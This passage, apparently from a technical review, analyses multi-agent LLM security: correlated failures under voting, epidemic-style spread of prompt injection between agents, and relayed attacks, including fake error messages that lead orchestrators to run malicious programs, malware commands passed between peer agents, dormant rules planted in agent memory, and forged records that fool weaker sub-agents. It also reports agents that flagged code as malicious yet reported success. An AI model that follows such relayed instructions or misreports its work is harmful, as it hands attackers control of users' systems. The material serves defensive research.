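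Correlation can also make a vote fail more often than a single agent. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, only fail in pairs: A with B 5% of the time, A with C 5%, and B with C 5%. Each agent then fails 10% of the time, but a majority vote fails 15% of the time, which is the highest rate possible for agents that each fail 10% of the time. In general, if $n$ agents each fail at rate $p$, the average number of agent failures is $np$. If every system failure involves at least $k$ agent failures, the system can't fail more often than $np/k$.

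### The OpenClaw figures

OpenClaw is a self-hosted multi-agent system whose agents can run commands on the host computer. A controller collects the actions they propose and, under the any-agent rule, executes an action if at least one agent proposes it. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability of compromise under this rule was 0.24 with one agent and 0.86 with seven. The paper also reports results for a majority rule, which executes an action only if at least half the agents propose it.

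In this table, the formula columns use $p = 0.24$ for every agent, and the last column is the limit $np/k$, which holds under any correlation:

| Agents | Any agent: reported | Any agent: formula | Majority: reported | Majority: formula | Majority: highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
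| 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Jamshidi and colleagues describe the any-agent figures as observed and report 800 trials for each configuration. But all of the figures are within 0.01 of $1-(1-p)^n$, a formula they state just before presenting them. They also say that the evaluation runs each agent independently and then aggregates the results. If so, the agents could not influence each other, and the rise to 0.86 comes from combining seven separate risks of 0.24. If seven agents had faced the same attacks together, some attacks would probably have fooled several of them at once, and the any-agent figure would have been lower than the formula's value.

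It is also hard to tell where the starting figure of 0.24 comes from. In the same paper's tests of single models, injection succeeded at a rate of 0.31 against DeepSeek-R1, 0.35 against Llama-4-Maverick and 0.37 against GPT-5.2. Three independent agents, one on each model, would give a rate of 0.72 under the any-agent rule, not 0.57.

Under independence, the risk with a majority rule should fall from 0.24 to 0.06 as the group grows to seven agents, but the reported risk doubles to 0.48. If each agent fails 24% of the time, the risk can't exceed 0.42 under any correlation, so either the agents failed more often in that test or the table contains an error. The paper's conclusion that a majority rule is safer than an any-agent rule still holds, but it would hold for any set of agents, since a majority can't propose an action unless at least one agent does.

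Even if 0.86 is accurate, it is the chance that at least one of seven agents produces an unsafe action, not a measure of spread from one agent to another. On average, 1.7 of the seven would do so, or 24%, the same share as before. That share would rise if compromised agents passed the attack on.

### Common-cause failure

The gains from requiring several failures depend heavily on independence. Agents that share a model, a prompt or a tool can fail together for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, adapt a standard way to model this from safety engineering. They take the failure probability of the strongest agent, $\theta^{\min}$, and assume that a fraction $\gamma$ of it comes from a shared cause:

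$$\theta^c = \gamma\,\theta^{\min}, \qquad \theta_a^i = \frac{\theta_a - \theta^c}{1-\theta^c}.$$

With probability $\theta^c$, the shared cause makes every agent fail at once. Otherwise, each agent $a$ fails independently with probability $\theta_a^i$, which keeps its overall rate at $\theta_a$. Applied to the two examples above, this gives:

| Shared fraction $\gamma$ | All three must fail, 20% each | Two of three must fail, 10% each |
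|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The risk for the system that needs three failures more than triples when only a tenth of the failures are shared, and the extra agents add no protection when all of them are shared.

Differences between attacks have a similar effect even if the agents share nothing obvious. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the expected rate at which a jailbreak works on all of $k$ attempts is the average of $p^k$ over the requests, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt works. This is higher than the average $p$ raised to the power $k$. The same mathematics applies to $k$ agents. Suppose half of all attacks fool an agent 40% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 20%, as before, but three agents that respond independently to each attack all fail in $0.5 \times 0.4^3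 = 3.2\%$ of cases, four times the $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ calculated from the average.

*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) warns that redundant checks can collapse in this way when safeguards assume that agents are independent. The same applies to layers of defence around one agent. Anthropic notes that an attack has to get past both its filter on incoming text and its block on dangerous tool calls. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, the pair would miss 1% if their failures were independent, but up to 10% if the same attacks got past both.

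### From agent tests to a system estimate

Tunctürk and colleagues use the common-cause model as part of a method for estimating a system's failure rate from tests of its agents. Their case study concerns accidental errors rather than attacks. A chain of agents looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns the official hazard statements. The researchers ran the last agent, which reads the page, on three different models and kept each statement that at least two of the three reported.

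Their structure function allows for a voter that can itself fail, for example because of a fault in the code that combines the answers:

$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

Here $\theta_V$ is the probability that the voter fails, and $\Phi$ is the probability that at least two of the three agents fail. The system's failure rate can't fall below $\theta_V$, however many agents a designer adds.

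Each model received nine substances, ten times each. On substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and a small open-weight Qwen model in 30 of 70. The ranges for the overall failure rate, calculated from these counts, reflect different prior assumptions but not sampling error. They were 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini, 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini and 33.9% to 37.7% for Qwen. For the voting system, with a voter that failed once in a thousand cases, the range was 3.6% to 6.2%.

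So neither Gemini's failure rate nor Qwen's is a lower bound on the system's. GPT-5-mini's might be, since voting didn't clearly improve on it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found a similar pattern with 15 models: a majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though 98.4% were answered correctly by at least one model.

If the voter failed 5% of the time, the system's range would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and the system would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

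Tunctürk and colleagues also estimated the failure rate directly from the votes and got 1.2% to 5.0%, which overlaps with the calculated range but is lower. Both estimates use the same runs, so comparing them tests the method's consistency, not its ability to predict new results. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single agents. In the remaining case, a server error removed Gemini's answer, so the other two agents had to agree, and one of them left out a statement. The structure function didn't include this fallback. An attacker who could take one voter offline might create the same situation on purpose.

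Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, with a perfect voter, moved the upper end of the system's range only from 6.1% to 7.1%, so common causes seem to matter little in their results. This is partly because of how they define $\gamma$. The shared failures are a fraction of the strongest agent's failures, and GPT-5-mini hardly ever failed, so their model can't represent a weakness that Gemini and Qwen share but GPT-5-mini doesn't.

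If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they should have failed together in about three of the 70 runs, but they never did. If all seven of Gemini's failures had coincided with Qwen's, the vote would have failed in about 10% of runs. Tunctürk and colleagues treat the lack of overlap as weak evidence because the failures were concentrated in a few substances. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so the probability of no overlap by chance alone is four in seven. An attacker, however, would search for an input that makes two of the models fail at once.

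## How can a rare compromise spread through a trust graph?

In the calculations for twenty agents, every agent met the attack from outside and resisted or failed independently. Agents that act on each other's messages can also pass an attack along, so an attack that rarely gets in may still compromise many agents once it does. Entry and transmission therefore need separate probabilities. The entry probability is the chance that an attack from outside compromises the first agent it reaches, and the transmission probability is the chance that a compromised agent compromises another agent it contacts.

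### From an email to the next agent

In the three-agent payment system, entry happens if the email agent begins to follow the instruction in the planted email. Transmission happens if the orchestrator then accepts that instruction, or an equivalent one, from the email agent's report. An agent that pays the attacker but reports nothing unusual causes harm without spreading the attack. An agent with no payment tool can still spread it by passing the instruction to an agent that has one.

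The compromise can also outlast the task. If the orchestrator saves the instruction in its long-term memory or a shared file, it will read the instruction again during later tasks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an attack in which one message stores a dormant rule and a later, ordinary-looking message triggers it. Replacing the model doesn't remove the rule, because it is stored in memory.

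A standalone test estimates at most the entry probability, because no other agent reads the tested agent's output. Suppose the email agent falls for 5% of attacks and each of the two handovers to the payment agent works half the time. The transfer then happens in 1.25% of attempts. If the email agent instead wrote to twenty agents that all trusted it, each successful attack could compromise twenty more agents, but the email agent's standalone score would still be 5%.

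A low entry probability doesn't imply a low transmission probability, even between identical agents. Suppose an agent has a 1% attack success rate because one attack in a hundred always works on it and the others never do. Any attack that has compromised one such agent will then always compromise a copy that reads the same text.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, found a large gap of this kind, though in agents that go wrong without an attacker. They ran 20 scenarios on each of four model setups. On ordinary tasks, the agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of scenarios. When told to continue from a half-finished record of another model's work, in which that model had already proposed the harmful tool call, the agents took the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of scenarios.

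Each scenario ran once per condition, so "0% to 5%" means none or one out of 20, and none out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 0% to 5% and 40% to 95%. But the records came from a model whose refusals the researchers had weakened, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on. Their 40% to 95% measures how often agents act on one rather forceful kind of message, which is only part of transmission.

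*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured more of the path. It simulated groups of personal assistants that had private memories and could not message each other. The assistants read and wrote documents for their users, who shared them. A poisoned document carried instructions designed to enter an assistant's memory and, from there, whatever the assistant wrote next. In the main version of the attack, the assistant also sent its new documents through the attacker's server, which restored the full text of the attack.

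The spread depended more on how often assistants came across infected documents than on how well they resisted them. An assistant that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time if it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and every time if it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model. Once the goal was in memory, it showed no measurable decay over 15 time steps, but infected assistants put it into only 69% of the documents they wrote. The adoption rates are high partly because the researchers had kept revising the attack for each model until it spread, which took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna.

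### The reproduction number

The reproduction number $R$, from epidemiology, combines contact and transmission. Here it is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises early in an outbreak. If each compromised agent contacts ten others and has a 20% chance of compromising each, then $R = 10 \times 0.2 = 2$.

The simplest model of what happens next is a branching process. One compromised agent compromises a random number of others, each of those does the same, and so on, with all of them acting independently. After $m$ rounds, the average number of newly compromised agents is $R^m$. If $R$ is below 1, this shrinks towards zero, and the average total, counting the first agent, is

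$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

If $R$ is above 1, the outbreak can grow without limit in the model, but it may also die out by chance while it is still small. Call the probability of dying out $q$. An outbreak dies out only if every agent that the first one compromises starts a line that also dies out. With $k$ such agents, the chance of that is $q^k$. Averaging over the possible values of $k$ gives

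$$q = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} P(k)\,q^k,$$

and $q$ is the smallest solution that isn't negative, as *Epidemiological Dynamics in Populations Structured by Neighbourhoods and Households* explains. If $k$ follows a Poisson distribution, which fits many contacts that each have a small chance of success, the equation becomes $q = e^{-R(1-q)}$. For $R = 2$, the solution is $q \approx 0.20$, so about 80% of entries lead to a large outbreak.

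Now suppose the entry probability $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the system faces $n = 50$ independent attacks. The chance that at least one gets in is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%. The chance of a large outbreak is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - \varepsilon(1-q)\bigr)^n = 1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.80)^{50} \approx 33\%.$$

With $R = 0.5$, attacks still get in 39% of the time, but large outbreaks don't occur. Each entry compromises $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ agents on average, including the first. About 61% of entries spread no further than that first agent, and roughly one in a hundred compromises more than ten agents.

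An agent with a benchmark score of 1% could therefore belong to a system with a 33% chance of a large outbreak or to one with no such chance. Halving the entry probability would lower the 33% chance only to 18%, while reducing $R$ below 1 would eliminate it.

With a Poisson distribution, compromised agents are all about equally good at spreading the attack. In the largest simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, with 30 assistants each, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Epidemiologists often model such uneven spreading with a negative binomial distribution, as in *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea*. In this distribution, a smaller dispersion parameter $k$ means that fewer agents do more of the spreading. In the simulations, $k$ was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With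 $k = 0.5$ and $R$ still 2 in the worked example, only 36% of entries take off, and the chance of a large outbreak falls from 33% to 16%.

The same simulations also produced estimates of $R$. Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps went on to infect an average of 1.3 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 2.1 (Kimi-K2.6) others. These figures come from three runs and 19 to 30 early infections per model. A single Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's figure would be about 1.4. The attack probably spreads faster than it dies out in these simulations, but the data aren't enough to rank the models.

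### When the agents differ

A single $R$ hides a lot if the agents have different tools, contacts and permissions. Epidemiologists deal with this by using a next-generation matrix, which records how many new infections of each type one infected member of each type causes (*Mathematical epidemiology* gives the standard construction). Matsuoka applies it to agents in an analysis of an "Order 66" scenario, named after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own side. The entry $B_{ij}$ is the expected number of type $j$ agents that one compromised agent of type $i$ durably compromises before someone removes it:

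$$B_{ij} = \lambda_{ij}\,\tau_i\,d_{ij}\,s_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

| Factor | Meaning | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_{ij}$, contact rate | Contacts with type $j$ agents per unit of time | Isolating agents' messages |
| $\tau_i$, active lifetime | How long the compromised agent stays active | Detection, revoking its credentials |
| $d_{ij}$, delivery | Chance that the attack arrives | Quarantining carriers |
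| $s_{ij}$, success | Chance that it works on the recipient | Strict parsing of incoming data |
| $p_{ij}$, persistence | Chance that the compromise lasts | Startup files that agents can't change |

Suppose there is only one type of agent. A compromised agent makes 4 contacts a day for 5 days, 80% of its messages arrive, 25% of those work, and half of the resulting compromises last. Then $B = 4 \times 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 2$, as in the worked example. If the operator found and reset compromised agents after 1.25 days, $B$ would be 0.5. The agents would be just as easy to fool, so their benchmark scores wouldn't change, but large outbreaks would no longer occur.

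Matsuoka's own example has two types: networked agents, which can write messages and shared files, and more isolated agents, which still read some of what the networked ones produce. The values are invented for illustration. With networked agents first, the matrix is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A networked agent compromises 0.75 other networked agents on average, and an isolated agent compromises 0.45 other isolated ones, so neither group could sustain an outbreak alone. But the attack can also spread between the groups in both directions, so the threshold applies to the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the number of new compromises is eventually multiplied each generation. Here it is 1.092, so the outbreak grows slowly, with about 2.4 times as many new compromises after ten generations. Matsuoka's second matrix, which represents the same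 system with messages isolated, imports quarantined and compromised agents removed faster, has a spectral radius of 0.381.

If both groups are below 1 on their own, the compromise grows when the product of the two cross terms exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1. In the first matrix, $0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.22$ exceeds $0.25 \times 0.55 = 0.1375$. Reducing 0.40 to 0.25 would bring the system exactly to the threshold. Applying this condition to a real system would therefore require fairly accurate estimates of all four numbers, which nobody seems to have yet.

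The matrix covers only spread from agent to agent. If a poisoned software update reaches a thousand agents at once, Matsuoka treats it as an outside event. Such an update could do enormous damage even in a system where $R$ is zero.

### Stars, chains and meshes

The layout of a system determines which contacts are possible. Suppose five agents are connected in a star, a one-way chain or a mesh, and each compromised agent gets one attempt, with a 50% chance of success, at every agent it can send messages to. The average number of compromised agents, including the first, is then:

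| Layout | First compromised agent | Average number compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Star | The hub | 3.0 |
| Star | An outer agent | 2.3 |
| One-way chain | The first in line | 1.9 |
| One-way chain | The last in line | 1.0 |
| Mesh | Any | 4.4 |

In the mesh, an agent that resists one compromised neighbour may still be compromised by another, so most outbreaks reach every agent. In the star, an attack that starts at an outer agent has to get through the hub before it can reach any other agent. Attacks by email or web page usually start at an outer agent, because designers tend to have sub-agents read outside material. If the hub browses the web itself, an attack can start there and reach the outer agents directly.

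Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how much the starting point matters in real multi-agent frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's system instructions and tracked which agents then relied on it, so the test skipped the entry step. In two star-shaped systems, built with CrewAI and LangGraph, the infection rate was 100% when the notice started at the hub. When it started at an outer agent, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

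These systems had four agents, so one infected agent would already be 25% of the system. If the figures are shares of agents, the outer agent itself must often have ignored the notice or never had a turn. In that case, the experiment exaggerates how well the hub blocks an attack.

Xie and colleagues also fitted an epidemic model to the three layouts. In their model, $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ carries the error in round $t$. Each infected agent that $i$ listens to has a chance $\beta$ of passing the error on, and $\delta$ is the rate at which agents recover:

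$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 otherwise. While infections are still rare, the error spreads if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the matrix of connections. The experiment had five agents, five rounds and 20 trials for each layout. The values of $\beta\rho(A)$ in this table follow from the published rates and connections:

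| Layout | Spread rate $\beta$ | Recovery rate $\delta$ | $\beta\rho(A)$ | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The chain has a threshold value of zero because nothing an agent sends can come back to it, so no outbreak can sustain itself. The error still reached 92% of the agents. The threshold value indicates only whether spread can continue indefinitely, and an error can pass through all five agents in a chain without doing so. In the payment system, the route from an outside sender to the payment agent is also a one-way chain, and the attacker only needs to reach the end of it once.

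Position seems to matter less in networks without a clear centre. In the 30-assistant simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 93% of the well-connected assistants and 92% of the others eventually caught the infection, counting only assistants that had at least five turns. The well-connected ones mostly caught it earlier, and the three assistants that infected the most others each had the most readers in their run.

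A trust graph drawn from the design documents may also leave out connections. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate copies of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, in their default containers, and found that one could read a file served from the other over a shared network. The researchers supplied the address, so the test shows that the connection exists, but not that an agent would find it.

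### How far does the epidemic analogy hold?

The branching process assumes that compromised agents act independently, but copies of the same model may all fall for the same email. If 50 copies do so together 1% of the time, the chance that the attack compromises any of them is 1%, rather than the 39% it would be if each copy failed independently. But when the attack succeeds, it compromises all 50 before any agent has sent a message.

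Most multi-agent systems are also too small for the theory of large outbreaks. *Heterogeneity matters* points out that branching processes have no built-in saturation, so they never run out of new victims, whereas one compromised agent in a five-agent system has only four others to infect. Even with 30 assistants, $R$ fell below 1 for every model after time step 15, as fewer clean assistants remained, and the number of infections grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially.

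An attack can also lose its ability to spread as agents rewrite it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a version without the attacker's server, in which the assistants had to copy the instructions from memory. Infected assistants left the attack out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first step, and about 65% at the second and third. By the third step only five documents still carried it, so the exact figure means little, but a model with a constant transmission probability would not have captured the decline. The copies that survived were mostly intact, so omission limited the attack more than garbling did.

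Operators also lower $R$ during an outbreak by resetting agents, changing permissions and blocking messages once they notice something wrong. How much a reset helps depends on where the attack is stored. In one simulation, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Wiping its author's memory would have left the document in circulation, where it could infect the author again. Attackers also adapt in ways that a virus can't, for example by studying the trust graph and targeting the hub.

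Rates fitted to one system may not carry over to another. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the "error" was a codeword, a random string with no meaning, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact string. An agent has no particular reason to resist such a string, but it may refuse a harmful instruction. The fit is also less impressive than it looks, because Xie and colleagues chose two parameters to match four data points for each layout. They also started the model with every agent equally infected, which discards the information about where the codeword came in. If $\beta$ measured only how susceptible the agents are, it should be similar in all three layouts, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92.

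The model's typical error was between 3 and 7 percentage points with the codeword, but rose to about 17 when the model was fitted to logs of real attacks. The spread rate for a star was 0.67 with the codeword, compared with 0.47 for attacks on LangGraph and 0.22 on CrewAI. A false claim inserted without any framing rarely affected the final result, but the same kind of claim presented as company policy succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI.

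Contact rates are a further source of error because researchers often have to assume them. *AgentWorm* (2026) estimates spread by multiplying the measured success rate of a self-copying attack, 40% to 84% depending on the model, by an assumed five contacts per cycle. That gives 2.00 to 4.20 new infections per infected agent per cycle. The paper also assumes that operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. Under these assumptions, even the most resistant model is about 21 times above the epidemic threshold. With one contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned up each cycle, that model would be below the threshold at the same 40% success rate.

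## Does an agent that resists an attack alone still resist it when another agent passes it on?

An agent can also change how an attack looks when passing it on to the next agent. In the three-agent payment system, the orchestrator reads the email agent's report, not the planted email. An orchestrator that would reject the email might accept the report, or the report might leave out the part that made the attack work. The orchestrator's score on hostile emails therefore doesn't measure how it handles reports about them.

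### What a relay changes

When one agent passes an attack to another, the most obvious change is that the attack now seems to come from inside the system instead of from an outsider. Even for a standalone agent, an attack's success depends on where it appears in the input. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) kept the wording of an attack on GPT-4o fixed and changed only its position. Moving it from a random position to a favoured one raised the success rate from 38.8% to 77.1% on one set of tests and from 25.6% to 34.7% on another. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied how much one agent trusted another that was asking it for help and might be given sensitive information. Across 1,488 interaction chains, more trust went with more risk.

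Agents also change the wording of what they pass on. According to *Facts Without Rules* (2026), an agent that summarises its work for the next one keeps the facts but tends to drop the short phrases that limit their use, such as a note that something is for the scheduler only, so the next agent sees an ordinary fact. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how doubt is lost in the same way. An agent may be unsure which of several answers is right, but it has to hand over one, and the next agent treats that one as settled. For example, an email agent that found an invoice slightly odd might report only an amount and an account number.

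The receiver also doesn't see the original evidence. The orchestrator can't check the sender's address if the report doesn't include it. It could open the email itself if it had the tools, but the designer probably delegated the reading so that the orchestrator wouldn't have to do it.

### Laundered requests

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) gave an early account of how agents can make an attacker's request look legitimate by passing it on. It uses the idea of a confused deputy from computer security, which is a program with legitimate permissions that an attacker tricks into misusing them.

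In their attack, a user asks a multi-agent system to open a file or web page. The attacker has put a fake error message in it, claiming that the content is only available to someone who runs a certain program. The agent that reads the message reports the error as if it were real. The orchestrator, trying to finish the user's task, tells another agent to run the program, which gives the attacker control of the computer. The attack exploits the fact that orchestrators are supposed to respond to errors by trying another approach.

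Triedman and colleagues tested the AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT frameworks with models that are now old. With GPT-4o, the web version of the attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. When a user openly asked the same systems to run a malicious program, GPT-4o never did, and it explicitly refused 72% of the time. Standard injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of trials. Gemini 1.5 Flash, by contrast, complied with 41% of the open requests, and the fake error worked on it between 2% and 60% of the time.

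The paper's headline range, 45% to 64% averaged across models, is less reliable. The paper gives one of the averages as 58%, but the four rates that go into it range from 60% to 100%, so their average can't be below 60%.

These results show that neither a refusal rate nor a standard injection score reliably predicts how well this attack works. They don't show that the relay caused the difference, because all the baseline tests also ran on multi-agent systems. Triedman and colleagues didn't test the fake error on a standalone agent with the same browser and ability to run code, and it might have fooled that agent as well.

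The logs contain clear cases of warnings that other agents did not act on. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote a warning into its output, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, an agent refused to write malicious code, so a second agent wrote some, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it.

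### The same command from a user, a document and a peer

Cai and colleagues cite *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) as finding 100% compliance with malicious requests from other agents, even by models that resist identical direct injections. The study tested whether 18 models could be made to install malware through a command terminal. Seventeen were vulnerable when a user sent the command directly, 15 when the agent found it hidden in a document, and all 18 when one agent found it in a document and asked a second agent, which had the terminal, to run it.

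A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once, over six different prompts with up to three runs each. The gap between the routes is smaller if we count prompts instead of models. Across all models, about 74% of the prompts worked when a user sent them, 58% when they were in a document, and 82% when they went through a peer. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | From the user | From a document | Through a peer |
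|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Resistance fell most in the models that best resisted attacks from a user when a peer agent made the request instead. But five of the 18 models, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, followed fewer attack prompts from a peer than from a user.

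The requests also differed in more than their source. In the user's and document's versions, the command was surrounded by pushy text, some of it oddly spelled and some ordering the model to ignore what it knew. The first agent in the pair removed all that and passed on the bare command. The second agent's system prompt also told it to expect requests from other agents. A real relay might well do the same things, so the higher rates are still relevant to the security of a system. But they don't separate the effect of trust in a peer from the effect of cleaner wording.

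In one case from the same study, relaying the attack through a second agent stopped it. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether a network address responds, and tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As standalone agents, all three attached the malicious command to the address, and it ran. When each model was tested in the two-agent system, the second agent took only the address from the message, so the command did not run.

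This is close to a counterexample to the strict claim, since the models, the tool and the attacker's goal were the same. But Lupinacci and colleagues used whichever prompt had worked best for each route, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, and three models is a small sample. The protection also depended on the tool. When they gave the second agent a file-search program with a built-in option for running commands, the attack succeeded with all three models.

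### A forged record in Claude Code and Codex

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) ran the most informative comparison so far. They used two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with each product's built-in way of creating sub-agents.

Wang and Mannby wrote 180 facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could answer from memory. Each fact came with a question that had two possible answers, such as which of two characters had designed a treaty. A genuine record in a folder of files gave the correct answer. They left that record in place and added a forgery that supported the wrong answer. A careful reader could notice that every forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the catalogue line that all genuine records had. They counted a trial as harmful if the system answered correctly without the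 forgery but gave the wrong answer with it.

In the "gloss" condition, the forgery was a note in which a senior archivist claimed that others had misread the record. The "stacked" condition combined such a note with a correction notice and several later sources that repeated the false claim, for five forged documents in a folder of 35. In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 was the sub-agent. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of the 180 facts ended in harm:

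| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker reader alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with same-tier sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Two controls show that nearly all the harm required both a forgery and a weaker sub-agent reading it for the orchestrator. When the orchestrator delegated to the weaker sub-agent but the folder contained no forgery, neither product gave a wrong answer on any of the 180 facts. When the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, the harm almost disappeared.

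Wang and Mannby found the same pattern in a simple agent program of their own, using a forgery that relied on repetition. Five pairings of a strong orchestrator with a weaker sub-agent each failed on 92 to 148 of the 180 facts, while three same-tier pairings each failed on one to six. The pattern also appeared in small tests with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive, where the orchestrator made no errors in 59 trials alone and 32 errors in 60 trials with a weaker sub-agent.

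### Worse than the orchestrator, better than the reader

In the stacked condition, Opus 5 alone failed on 0.6% of the facts, the two-agent system on 42%, and Haiku 4.5 alone on 76%. Whether the single-agent failure rate was a lower bound therefore depends on which agent we use. Opus 5's rate was a lower bound, but it would have made the system look much safer than it was. Haiku's rate was 34 percentage points higher than the system's, so it wasn't a lower bound.

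The gloss results are inconclusive for the weaker reader. The system did slightly better than its reader in both products, but the differences (22 against 20 and 58 against 44) could be due to chance.

The stacked test violated at least one of the four conditions under which the bound follows from probability. A fooled sub-agent wasn't enough to cause harm, because the orchestrator still had to accept its report. Haiku may also have behaved differently as a sub-agent than it did alone, because Opus 5's brief asked it what the files contained, while the standalone test made it choose between two named answers.

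Wang and Mannby's figures support the claim that a weak reader can ruin a strong orchestrator's performance. They do not support the paper's stronger conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, because the system in the stacked condition was considerably safer than its weakest agent.

Whether Haiku got a fact wrong alone did not help predict whether the system would fail on it. The system failed on 57 of the 136 facts that Haiku got wrong (42%) and on 18 of the 44 that Haiku got right (41%). Some of this mismatch is noise, since two runs of the same test on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time. There was a modest connection in Codex, where the system failed on 34% of the facts that GPT-5.6 Terra had gotten wrong and on 20% of the others.

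The paper's total of only two harmful answers in 1,080 trials without delegation also makes the orchestrators look more reliable than they were, because it leaves out the forgeries that fooled an orchestrator reading alone. A plain correction notice fooled GPT-5.6 Sol on 172 of 180 facts, and the stacked forgery fooled it on 99. When Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws from the correction notice, Opus 5 accepted it on 175 facts when reading alone and on 173 with a sub-agent. Delegation can add harm only when the orchestrator would have caught the forgery and the sub-agent might not.

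Wang and Mannby also forced delegation by removing the Claude Code orchestrator's file tools and instructing the Codex orchestrator to delegate, so neither could choose to open a suspicious file itself. An orchestrator might do that in ordinary use, and the paper doesn't measure how often.

The harm was also only a wrong answer to a question with two options, and agents might resist more if the attack called for a payment or a data leak. The forged file that worked looked like a record and contained no instructions. When the file contained an explicit instruction to the agent, which is the kind of attack most injection benchmarks use, the attack failed in every setup tested. An injection score for either model would therefore not have measured its vulnerability to the attack that worked.

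### What the sub-agent's report left out

Claude Code lets researchers read the sub-agent's reports to the orchestrator. When Opus 5 opened the stacked forgery itself, it remarked on the missing provenance in all 180 trials. Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. Harm followed in 22% of the trials where the report mentioned it (21 of 96) and 64% of those where it didn't (54 of 84).

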